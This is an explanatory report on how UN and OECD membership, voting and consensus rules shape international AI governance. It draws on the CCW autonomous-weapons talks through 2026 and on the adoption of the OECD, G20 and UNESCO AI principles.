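# Why the UN and the OECD struggle to host AI governance

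## How the UN and the OECD admit members and take decisions

The United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are two of the main organisations in which governments discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, and it works on issues from peacekeeping to public health. In December 1960, twenty governments signed the convention that established the OECD, which is based in Paris. It now has 38 members, most of them rich democracies, and deals mainly with economic policy. Its staff collect data, compare what governments do and help them write common standards. OECD members adopted a set of AI Principles in 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. UN members have since created a Scientific Panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

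The UN and the OECD both struggle to host the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models, so their governments matter most for frontier risk, the severe harm that such models could cause through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Both countries belong to the UN but disagree about what it should do on AI. Only the United States belongs to the OECD. How far either organisation can overcome its difficulty depends on decades-old rules about who may join, how many votes a text needs, whom it binds and who pays.

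### Voting and money in the UN

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly under Article 18 of the UN Charter, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. The Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, which is broad enough to include AI, but on nearly all of it the Assembly can only make recommendations. Even governments that vote for a recommendation have no legal duty to carry it out. The Assembly has more power over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget, divides the cost among the members and may set up any subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary.

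Most General Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions" need two-thirds, and under the Charter these include recommendations on peace and security, the admission or expulsion of members, and the budget. If all 193 members voted, the two thresholds would be 97 and 129, but they are often lower because abstentions do not count as votes. In March 2026 the Assembly declared the trafficking and enslavement of Africans the gravest crime against humanity by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. Only 126 votes counted, so 84 in favour would have met even the two-thirds rule. The framing of an AI resolution can affect which threshold applies. A resolution about sharing the benefits of AI would normally need only a simple majority, while one that made recommendations about AI as a threat to international peace would need two-thirds.

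The Security Council is the one UN organ that can bind states on matters of peace and security. It has fifteen members. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. The Charter also requires the General Assembly to refer any question of peace and security that requires action to the Council, and limits the Assembly's power to make recommendations on a dispute the Council is already handling. The Council could, in principle, order governments to restrain a dangerous AI project, but the United States or China could veto the order.

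The Security Council must recommend a new UN member before the General Assembly votes on its admission. This matters little for AI governance, since nearly every state already belongs to the UN.

Large contributors have more influence over the UN budget through their payments than through their votes. Each has one vote, like every other member, and a two-thirds majority can outvote it, but the UN still depends on it to send the money. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member loses its General Assembly vote only when its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, and even then the Assembly may let it vote if the cause was beyond its control. A government that dislikes a new UN body can therefore be outvoted on it and then pay late, or pay less, for a long time before the penalty applies. Anything the Assembly creates for AI faces this risk, at least to the extent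 that it draws on the regular budget.

### Consensus as a habit

Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for the organisers of student simulations. Consensus means that the Assembly adopts a text without a vote, so there is no consensus if even one of the 193 members asks for a vote. A government that dislikes a text can still let it through and explain its reservations for the record. Members have good reason to seek consensus because resolutions are not binding, and governments that helped to settle the wording, or at least accepted it, are more likely to act on it than governments that lost a vote.

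Under a strict consensus rule, a text passes only if no participant formally objects. In the UN General Assembly, a single objector can prevent consensus, but the majority can still call a vote and adopt the text. Some other UN negotiations don't have that option in practice, so a single objection can block the text.

The Assembly's habit of adopting resolutions by consensus has weakened. In autumn 2025 Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union in the Assembly's committee on social and human rights questions, regretted that "almost all previously consensual resolutions have been called to a vote", according to a UN summary of the meeting. Seemingly uncontroversial subjects were soon put to a vote too. The Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, EDA's *Abstimmungsverhalten der CH in der 80 UNO GV* (2026), shows that the Assembly created an International Coffee Day in March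 2026 by 150 votes to 1 and settled the format of a meeting on road safety by 149 to 1. Some texts still passed without a vote, including one on the UN's working capital for 2026.

Much of the change comes from the United States. It voted against 90% of the resolutions that the General Assembly passed by vote in 2025, according to a Japanese newspaper's count cited in News Arena's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). The count excludes resolutions passed by consensus, so it overstates the share of all resolutions that the US opposed. The opposition reflects a view that the UN should focus on peace and security, which American diplomats called "getting the UN back to basics" in a December 2025 statement that appears in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025). A government that holds this view has a reason to resist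 new UN work on AI, whatever the merits of a particular text.

The General Assembly can pass resolutions that the United States opposes. In May 2026 a large majority backed strong action on climate change after the United States had lobbied against the resolution, as Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change* (2026) reported. But the resolution was nonbinding, so the United States did not have to follow it. An Assembly majority could pass a similar resolution on frontier AI, though it would not be binding either.

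### Decisions in the OECD

The OECD works under a stricter rule. The *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960) provides for two main kinds of act: decisions, which bind the members, and recommendations, such as the AI Principles, which do not. Article 6 requires the "mutual agreement of all the Members" for both. Any member, whether Iceland or the United States, can block a text by objecting. If a member abstains instead, the text passes and applies to the others.

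These rules are somewhat flexible. Members may agree unanimously to use another procedure in special cases, and in 2014 the Council, where all members sit, adopted several changes to its decision-making on that basis. A binding decision applies to a member only after that member has completed its own constitutional procedures. Article 12 also lets the organisation invite non-member governments to take part in its activities on terms the Council sets, which matters a good deal for China.

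The Council also approves the budget and decides how to divide the general expenses. The Convention lets it finance other spending on any basis it chooses, so a few interested governments can pay for work that the rest do not want to fund, provided the others allow it. The OECD's general rule of mutual agreement protects large contributors from being outvoted on the budget, which can happen in the UN Assembly.

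### How a country joins the OECD

Under Article 16 of the OECD Convention, a country can join only if the Council unanimously invites it. A member may abstain from that decision only if the Council unanimously allows it.

The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) describes three points at which the Council makes a decision on accession. The Council first decides whether to open accession talks, either at a country's request or on its own initiative. It then adopts a roadmap, which lists the reviews the candidate must undergo. OECD committees compare the candidate's laws and practices with OECD standards in fields such as trade, investment and public governance, often ask for reforms, and send the Council their formal opinions. Finally, the Council decides whether to invite the country to join. It may add political conditions to the technical ones, according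 to *Accession to the OECD*, a guide from Business at OECD, the body that represents employers' groups at the organisation. The country becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government.

Based on the dates in the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, countries that have completed accession since 2007 took between three and seven years. Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia began in 2007 and joined in 2010. Latvia and Lithuania each took a little over three years, Costa Rica six and Colombia almost seven. Russia also began in 2007, but the Council put its talks on hold in 2014 and ended them on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

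The OECD now has eight candidates for membership. It opened accession talks with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania in January 2022, and with Indonesia and Thailand in 2024. Romania is closest to finishing by the formal count. Its prime minister, Luca Niculescu, told the Council on 7 December 2026 that the country had closed 24 of its 25 chapters and had only trade left, as AGERPRES's *PM Niculescu* (2026) reported. Croatia has completed reviews by 21 of 25 committees.

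Both countries and Bulgaria are waiting for the United States. On 30 November Bulgaria's ambassador to the European Union said publicly that the United States had not yet consented to any of the three in the OECD's Trade Committee, according to Vecernji.ba's *Kako je i Hrvatska postala žrtva trgovinskog rata?* Croatia's economy minister blamed trade friction between the European Union and the United States and denied that any shortcoming in Croatia's bid had caused the delay, according to Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026). The minister has an interest in that explanation, but if it is right, one member is holding up three close allies over a dispute that has little to do with their fitness to join. Nothing in the OECD's rules prevents this, and a government could hold up a text on AI for equally unrelated reasons.

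### Members, candidates, Key Partners and adherents

Countries can have several kinds of relationship with the OECD besides membership. The OECD's *Members and partners* distinguishes between members, accession candidates and five large economies that it calls Key Partners. A state that has accepted a particular OECD standard is also called an adherent to that standard, whether or not it is a member. The member names below match those in *Member states and partner countries of the OECD*, a list from BML, an Austrian ministry.

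| Status | What it involves | States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A seat and a vote in the Council; the power to block | Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Mexico, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |
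| Accession candidate | Committee reviews under a roadmap; no vote in the Council | Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania, Thailand |
| Key Partner | A part in policy discussions, surveys and statistics; no vote in the Council | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, South Africa |
| Adherent | Acceptance of one particular standard | Different for each standard |

A state can hold more than one of these positions. Brazil and Indonesia are both Key Partners and candidates. Thailand had adhered to several OECD standards before it became a candidate (OECD, 2025). Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*, reports that Ukraine completed the steps to join the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention in December 2026 and that its foreign minister called this a milestone towards membership. Six months earlier, its government was still waiting for accession talks to open,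 according to Radio Svoboda's *Свириденко розраховує на старт переговорів щодо членства в ОЕСР «найближчим часом»*. The OECD's standards therefore apply well beyond its membership, but only members can vote on them.

### China's position

China is an OECD Key Partner, not a member or a candidate for membership. Its officials can join policy discussions in OECD bodies, and OECD databases include its statistics, but it has no seat on the OECD Council and cannot approve or block the Council's decisions.

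The OECD has not formally ruled out Chinese membership. In 2007 ministers asked for closer cooperation with China and four other countries, now called Key Partners, "with a view to possible membership", and two of the five have since become candidates. If China applied, the OECD framework would have the Secretary-General prepare a proposal for the Council, as for any other Key Partner. Four criteria would then apply: like-mindedness, being a significant player, mutual benefit, and "global considerations", which means the overall balance of the membership. China would easily qualify as a significant player but would do badly on like-mindedness, because the framework describes OECD members as committed to democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open markets. It would also need the agreement of all 38 members, including the United States. Chinese membership within the next few years therefore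 looks very unlikely. Even if the Council were willing, the process would probably take at least three years.

China has nonetheless accepted some OECD work. The framework counts endorsement of the G20/OECD Corporate Governance Principles as equivalent to adherence, and every member of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, has endorsed them. In 2019 the G20 also adopted AI principles based on the OECD's. A text that began among OECD members can thus reach China through another body, though China will not have drafted the original wording.

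### Universal forums, club forums and forum shopping

A universal forum, such as the UN General Assembly, is open to all states. In a club forum, existing members choose who may join. The OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) are both club forums. A group of governments founded GPAI in 2020 and merged it with the OECD's AI work in 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, an applicant must adhere to the OECD's AI Principles, pay €20,000 a year and win the consensus of the existing members. GPAI's 46 member countries include India, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which do not belong to the OECD, but China is not a member.

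Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the result a state wants. For example, governments had for years negotiated the main international tax rules at the OECD. In 2023 African states took the subject to the General Assembly, where they could get a majority, and won a vote to begin work towards a UN tax convention despite opposition from most OECD members. Governments could do the same with AI, since one that expects to lose in one organisation can usually find another with an AI programme.

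The contrast between the two kinds of forum suggests the hypothesis that the more states a forum includes, and the more they differ, the harder it should be for them to agree on anything specific. A small group of similar states should agree faster, but its agreement would leave out governments whose cooperation it needs. OECD members seem to hold a similar view of their own organisation. Their 2017 framework says that the OECD "need not be universal to be effective", and that membership could eventually reach about 50 but should grow only at a pace that keeps the organisation effective.

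The formal rules make agreement harder in the OECD than in the UN General Assembly. An ordinary Assembly resolution needs at most 97 of 193 votes to pass, while one objection among 38 members can stop an OECD recommendation. If the OECD still agrees more easily, the reason must be whom it admits. Its years of review select governments that already share most of their assumptions, so members can tolerate a veto rule that few of them want to use. This can change quickly when a powerful member falls out with the others, as the delay to the three European candidates shows.

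The number of states in a negotiation may matter much less than the relationship between the United States and China. The two might fail to agree on frontier risk even if they met alone, in which case a smaller forum would not help. The record of AI negotiations can help separate these explanations. If small groups that include both powers reach specific agreements while large groups do not, the number of states is the more likely obstacle. If the small groups fail too, the obstacle is the rivalry or the subject itself.

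### Hosting, standard-setting and enforcement

How much this trade-off matters depends on what governments want a forum to do. A frontier-risk dialogue, meaning regular talks between governments about frontier risk, with developers and scientists where useful, can work without an agreed text, provided the right governments attend, send people who know the subject and speak with some candour. Both organisations have the legal power to host one. The UN can invite everyone, and the OECD can invite China under Article 12, but China would attend as a guest, on terms set by a Council in which the United States has a vote and China does not.

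Writing a standard requires more agreement, because the drafters have to settle on its wording. But a group of like-minded states can draft it and others can adhere later, as many have with OECD standards, so a major power's absence at the start may matter less over time. It is still a serious handicap if the absent state is home to some of the developers the standard is about.

Enforcing a rule is much harder still, because it requires the authority to bind a state, a way to find out whether the state has complied, and a response if it has not. OECD decisions bind only members, and the OECD Convention contains no penalty for a member that ignores one, so members rely on reviewing and pressuring each other. The UN Security Council can impose penalties, but the United States and China can each veto them. Neither organisation could currently enforce a limit on frontier AI in both countries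 unless both governments had already accepted it.

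## Consensus in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, began in 2013 and have always worked by consensus. A single government can therefore block a text, whereas in the General Assembly a majority could outvote it. The talks are the longest UN negotiation on an AI question, so they provide the best record of how a single objection can affect the outcome.

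### How the convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. The convention itself is a framework. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) explains that the restrictions are in five protocols, each on one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government can stay out of one it dislikes.

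The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. At the fifth review conference, in 2016, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). Despite the group's name, any party can take part, and governments send diplomats as well as technical experts. The group drafts reports, and the parties decide what it should do next.

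Both levels work by consensus, so one state can hold up the work at several points. If the state rejects the agenda, a formal meeting cannot begin work. If it rejects a mandate, the group either stops or continues with a weaker task that the state will accept. It can likewise block or weaken any sentence of a report. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW began as an aspiration and gradually became a requirement.

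### From first discussions to a draft text

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following spring. They held two more informal meetings before creating the expert group. The group was due to hold its first session in August 2017, but it did not meet until November because some states had not paid their contributions.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to machines. The principles also say that the group's work should not hamper civilian uses of the technology. They are not binding and do not ban any weapons, which is largely why every party could accept them. Supporters of a treaty could treat them as a foundation for one, while opponents could cite them as proof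 that existing law was enough.

By the review conference of December 2021, many states wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but the conference ended without one. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the states opposed. In 2018, China had supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that few systems would count. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the expert group's agenda, and the group had to hold its discussions informally.

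In 2023 the parties compromised by telling the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a later United Nations report. States could therefore draft the possible contents of a treaty without agreeing that there should be one. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

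The Netherlands, which chaired the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. States disagreed even about what to call the weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping the word "lethal". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could agree to a paragraph one year and reopen it the next.

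Support for starting negotiations still grew. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Supporters had no chance to press the point at the parties' annual meeting in November 2025. The organisers had cut it from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Varella, who wants a treaty, adds that few governments seemed willing to chair the next review conference after years of procedural obstruction.

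The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report included an agreed text defining the weapons, which gave the parties a rough agreement on the subject of their talks after almost thirteen years. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

### The General Assembly votes

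In 2023, Austria and other frustrated states had already taken the issue of autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, where more than 60 countries outside the CCW could also take part. This was forum shopping, though they presented it as support for the Geneva talks. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution each autumn.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstentions | United States |
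|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. Belarus, India, Mali and Niger also voted against in 2023, when China abstained, as did Belarus and North Korea in 2024. On 29 October 2026 the resolution won 163 votes, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The votes publicly showed how many states were in the majority, which the CCW never does. They also led to a report by the Secretary-General and consultations in New York, but they could not oblige any state to negotiate.

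The United States went from supporting to opposing the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2025, after a change of president. It made the same switch on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which passed by 166 votes to 5 on the same day in November 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", an objection that is not specific to weapons. By then the United States was voting against most of what came to a vote in the Assembly, so the switch may owe as much to its view of the UN as to its view of autonomous weapons.

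### The review conference of November 2026

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and the Seventh Review Conference was the last real chance to meet it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version ending in 2028. Løvold reported the day before the conference opened that Russia and the United States opposed Schialer's version.

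The first dispute was over observers' speaking rights rather than autonomous weapons. The European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia wanted to confine observers to the end of the day and to cut them off if any party complained that they were being political. Even the United States objected to these conditions. On 12 and 13 November, Russia withheld consent at two annual CCW meetings, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, and both ended without an agenda. Russia then blocked the agenda of the review conference when it opened on 16 November, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported.

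The conference did discuss autonomous weapons, and a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to that proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private.

| Stage | Proposed task |
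|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and nonbinding parts |
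| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties adopted the last version shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. It gives them until 2028 to develop an instrument and leaves open whether that instrument will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. On paper, the parties have moved since 2023 from developing elements of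 an instrument to developing the instrument itself, but any of them can still block it in 2028.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but he says Russia held out in the last hours, reportedly over the word "negotiate". It's hard to know whether the United States would have blocked the word if Russia hadn't. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a text can let another object, and there is no recorded vote to show who else would have opposed it.

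### Did consensus waste a decade?

There is a good case that consensus failed. More than 100 states wanted binding rules by 2026, but none exist, and several armies have continued to develop and use the weapons. The CCW has passed no new law regulating any kind of weapon in 30 years, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises. States that lost patience with it over landmines and cluster munitions wrote treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008. Before the review conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a similar treaty for autonomous weapons.

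The majority of states, which wanted a treaty, could have left the talks at any time since 2013 but chose to stay. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out three of the states best placed to build such weapons. No voting rule could have made them accept a treaty. The consensus rule did real but narrower damage by letting opponents of a treaty edit their rivals' proposal until little remained and letting Russia use up meeting time on a quarrel with the European Union.

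Defenders of consensus argue that only consensus would have kept the military powers in the talks. Those powers stayed for thirteen years and accepted a common text in September 2026. After the November conference, negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function.

This argument is untested, because the CCW has never tried a rule other than consensus and nobody has seen which states would leave under one. The major powers also needed a veto less than the argument suggests, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then ignored it. They resisted anyway, presumably because even a treaty they never joined would create a standard for others to judge them by.

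An earlier case is also evidence against the claim that only consensus works. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a UN conference that worked by consensus. Within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia stayed out, and the United States signed but never ratified. But China, which had abstained, joined in 2020, so adopting the treaty by vote did not keep out every major power.

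Consensus probably helped keep Russia and the United States in the Geneva talks, but their presence achieved little. In August 2026, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, argued that both the United States and China were abandoning efforts to limit AI in warfare. The United States had reversed its position in 2025 even though the rules in Geneva and New York had not changed, which suggests that what the large military powers wanted mattered more than the procedure. The procedure did, however, determine how much the other states could do without them.

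### Limits of the comparison with civilian AI

Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that consensus at the UN could reduce talks on AI in general to the lowest common denominator. The weapons talks are consistent with that warning but are a poor test of it, because governments buy and use weapons and know roughly what their own armies have, whereas private companies build most frontier AI and may know more about a new model than a government does. The weapons talks provide no evidence on whether those companies would share what they know, or whether governments would compromise more readily over accidents that could hurt them all than over a military advantage.

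Russia, the main objector, would also matter less in talks on frontier AI risk. It has a large army and is fighting a war, so a treaty on autonomous weapons without it would have an obvious gap. But it has no leading frontier AI company, so talks on frontier risk could leave it out with much less loss and avoid the veto that did most to shape the result in Geneva. The Geneva talks are weaker evidence of whether the United States and China could agree on their own, because the two countries never had to try. The UN's newer AI bodies exclude military uses, so governments may behave differently there.

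The procedural lesson applies more readily to a dialogue on frontier risk, which could do without an agreed text but would still need an agenda and a list of who may speak. In November 2026, one government held up three meetings in a week over the agenda and who could speak.

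## The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI, 2016 to 2024

The OECD adopted a standard on civilian AI in May 2019, a year after it decided to write one. Any of its members could have blocked the text, just as any party can in the Geneva weapons talks, which by then had gone on for five years. Canada and France meanwhile spent two years setting up a separate body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), with many of the same governments. Four years after the launch, GPAI's members merged it into the OECD's AI programme. Both projects relied on like-minded states, so comparing their outcomes helps show how much shared values can achieve.

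### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD began its AI work in 2016 with a forum on where the technology was heading. That year, the G7's technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan, and made the first proposal for international governance of AI, according to Andrew Wyckoff's *A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024). Wyckoff ran the OECD's science and technology directorate when it worked on the principles, so he knows the history well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

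In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to form a group of more than 50 experts to work out what a set of principles should contain. According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group met twice in Paris in autumn 2018, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. The committee turned the group's work into a draft, which it approved in mid-March, and ministers adopted the draft on 22 May.

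Several things made this pace possible. OECD staff had already studied the subject for two years. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that had to approve its work. According to TUAC, the OECD's trade union advisory body, many of the experts had been nominated by national delegations, by TUAC itself and by its business counterpart. Most of the governments and lobbies that might have objected to the draft in March had therefore helped to write it.

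The OECD's list of participants also includes people from outside its membership. Russia sent two experts, although its bid for membership had stalled, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent one each. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was represented, as were two of the leading AI developers of the time, OpenAI by Jack Clark and DeepMind by Verity Harding. No Chinese delegation took part. Russia was able to help with the drafting without being a member, or even on good terms with the OECD, so China's non-membership does not fully explain its absence.

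### What the principles ask for

The text has two sections. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

- AI should benefit people and the planet.
- It should respect human rights, democratic values and fairness.
- People should be able to learn when they are dealing with AI and to challenge its decisions.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
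- Those who run them should be accountable for how they work.

The second section has five recommendations for governments, which cover research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international cooperation.

The safety principle bears most directly on frontier risk. Under the 2019 version, AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use or foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should manage risks throughout a system's life. But the text does not define an unreasonable risk, provide a test for one or assign anyone to decide. Several of the duties also apply only as "appropriate to the context", which leaves developers considerable discretion.

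The members have since revised the text twice. The 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives". In 2023 members changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives" and made clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. The committee approved the change on 16 October and the Council adopted it on 8 November. In May 2024 ministers added intentional misuse to the risks that developers should address. They also called for mechanisms for people to override, repair or safely shut down a system that shows "undesired behaviour", according to the current OECD text. These changes brought the principles closer to addressing loss of control of an AI system, but the principles still set no threshold or test.

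The first 42 countries to adopt the principles were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All six non-members were already in accession or would become candidates within three years, so they had, or would soon have, a reason to show that they could meet OECD standards. Later adherents are more varied, and by the end of 2023 they included Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) reported that Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025 as one of ten non-members.

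The OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow the principles. Its 2024 review of the first five years found that 41 of the 46 adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017. Many would probably have written a strategy anyway, because interest in AI grew almost everywhere in those years. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty are better evidence of influence, because both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system when lawmakers could easily have written their own.

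### How the text reached China

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and put AI on the group's agenda for the first time. Trade and digital ministers met on 8 and 9 June, 18 days after the OECD adopted its principles. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the main question on AI was whether the G20 could agree on the same text, since China and Russia were taking part but had not signed up to the OECD's version.

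The ministers agreed on a set of G20 AI Principles and attached them to their statement, describing them as non-binding and drawn from the OECD's, as AGORA's *G20 Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* records. The G20's leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. China had thus accepted the OECD's five principles, even the sentence asking AI actors to respect human rights and democratic values. It did so without joining the OECD, adhering to its Recommendation or taking part in the drafting.

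The annex that the G20 (2019) adopted "supports" the first section of the OECD text, which sets out principles for those who build and use AI. It only "takes note" of the second, which contains recommendations to governments, including the one on international cooperation. Diplomats use "takes note" to acknowledge a text without endorsing it. The G20 also left out the OECD's arrangements for follow-up. The OECD had told a standing committee to monitor what adherents did and report within five years, but the G20 has no permanent staff who could do this.

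A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20's digital ministers supported both sections. In their statement, published by Eye of Riyadh, each government promised to advance them "in accordance with national priorities". Their support restored the missing endorsement, but the wording let each government decide how much to do.

It is hard to tell whether any of this changed policy in China. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, found notable progress on ethical problems in particular sectors but a large gap between China's broad AI principles and its laws, standards and practice. China also published its own AI principles in 2019, so even if its policy closely matched the G20 text, that wouldn't show the text was the cause.

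### UNESCO's slower and broader text

UNESCO is a useful comparison because it has nearly the same membership as the UN. In November 2019 its General Conference, where every member has a vote, asked for a global text on the ethics of AI. A group of 24 experts wrote a first draft in 2020, governments negotiated it in 2021, and all 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November. The process took two years, only twice as long as the OECD's, even though UNESCO had more than five times as many members and did most of the work during the pandemic.

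The UNESCO text is much longer than the OECD's. It sets out four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy, including gender, culture, education, health and the environment. It is also more specific in at least one place, since it opposes the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and the OECD's principles do not. China accepted the UNESCO text along with the other member states but continued to run one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

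The United States had no part in UNESCO's decision because it had left the organization at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023. The near-universal text was therefore adopted without the country that had the most advanced AI companies, while the OECD's was adopted without China. In 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026.

| | OECD principles | G20 AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation |
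|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | May 2019 | June 2019 | November 2021 |
| Time taken | 12 months | 18 days after the OECD text | 24 months |
| First adopters | 42 countries | 19 countries and the European Union | 193 countries |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up | Policy database and reports to the Council | Left to later presidencies | Readiness assessments and reports by members |

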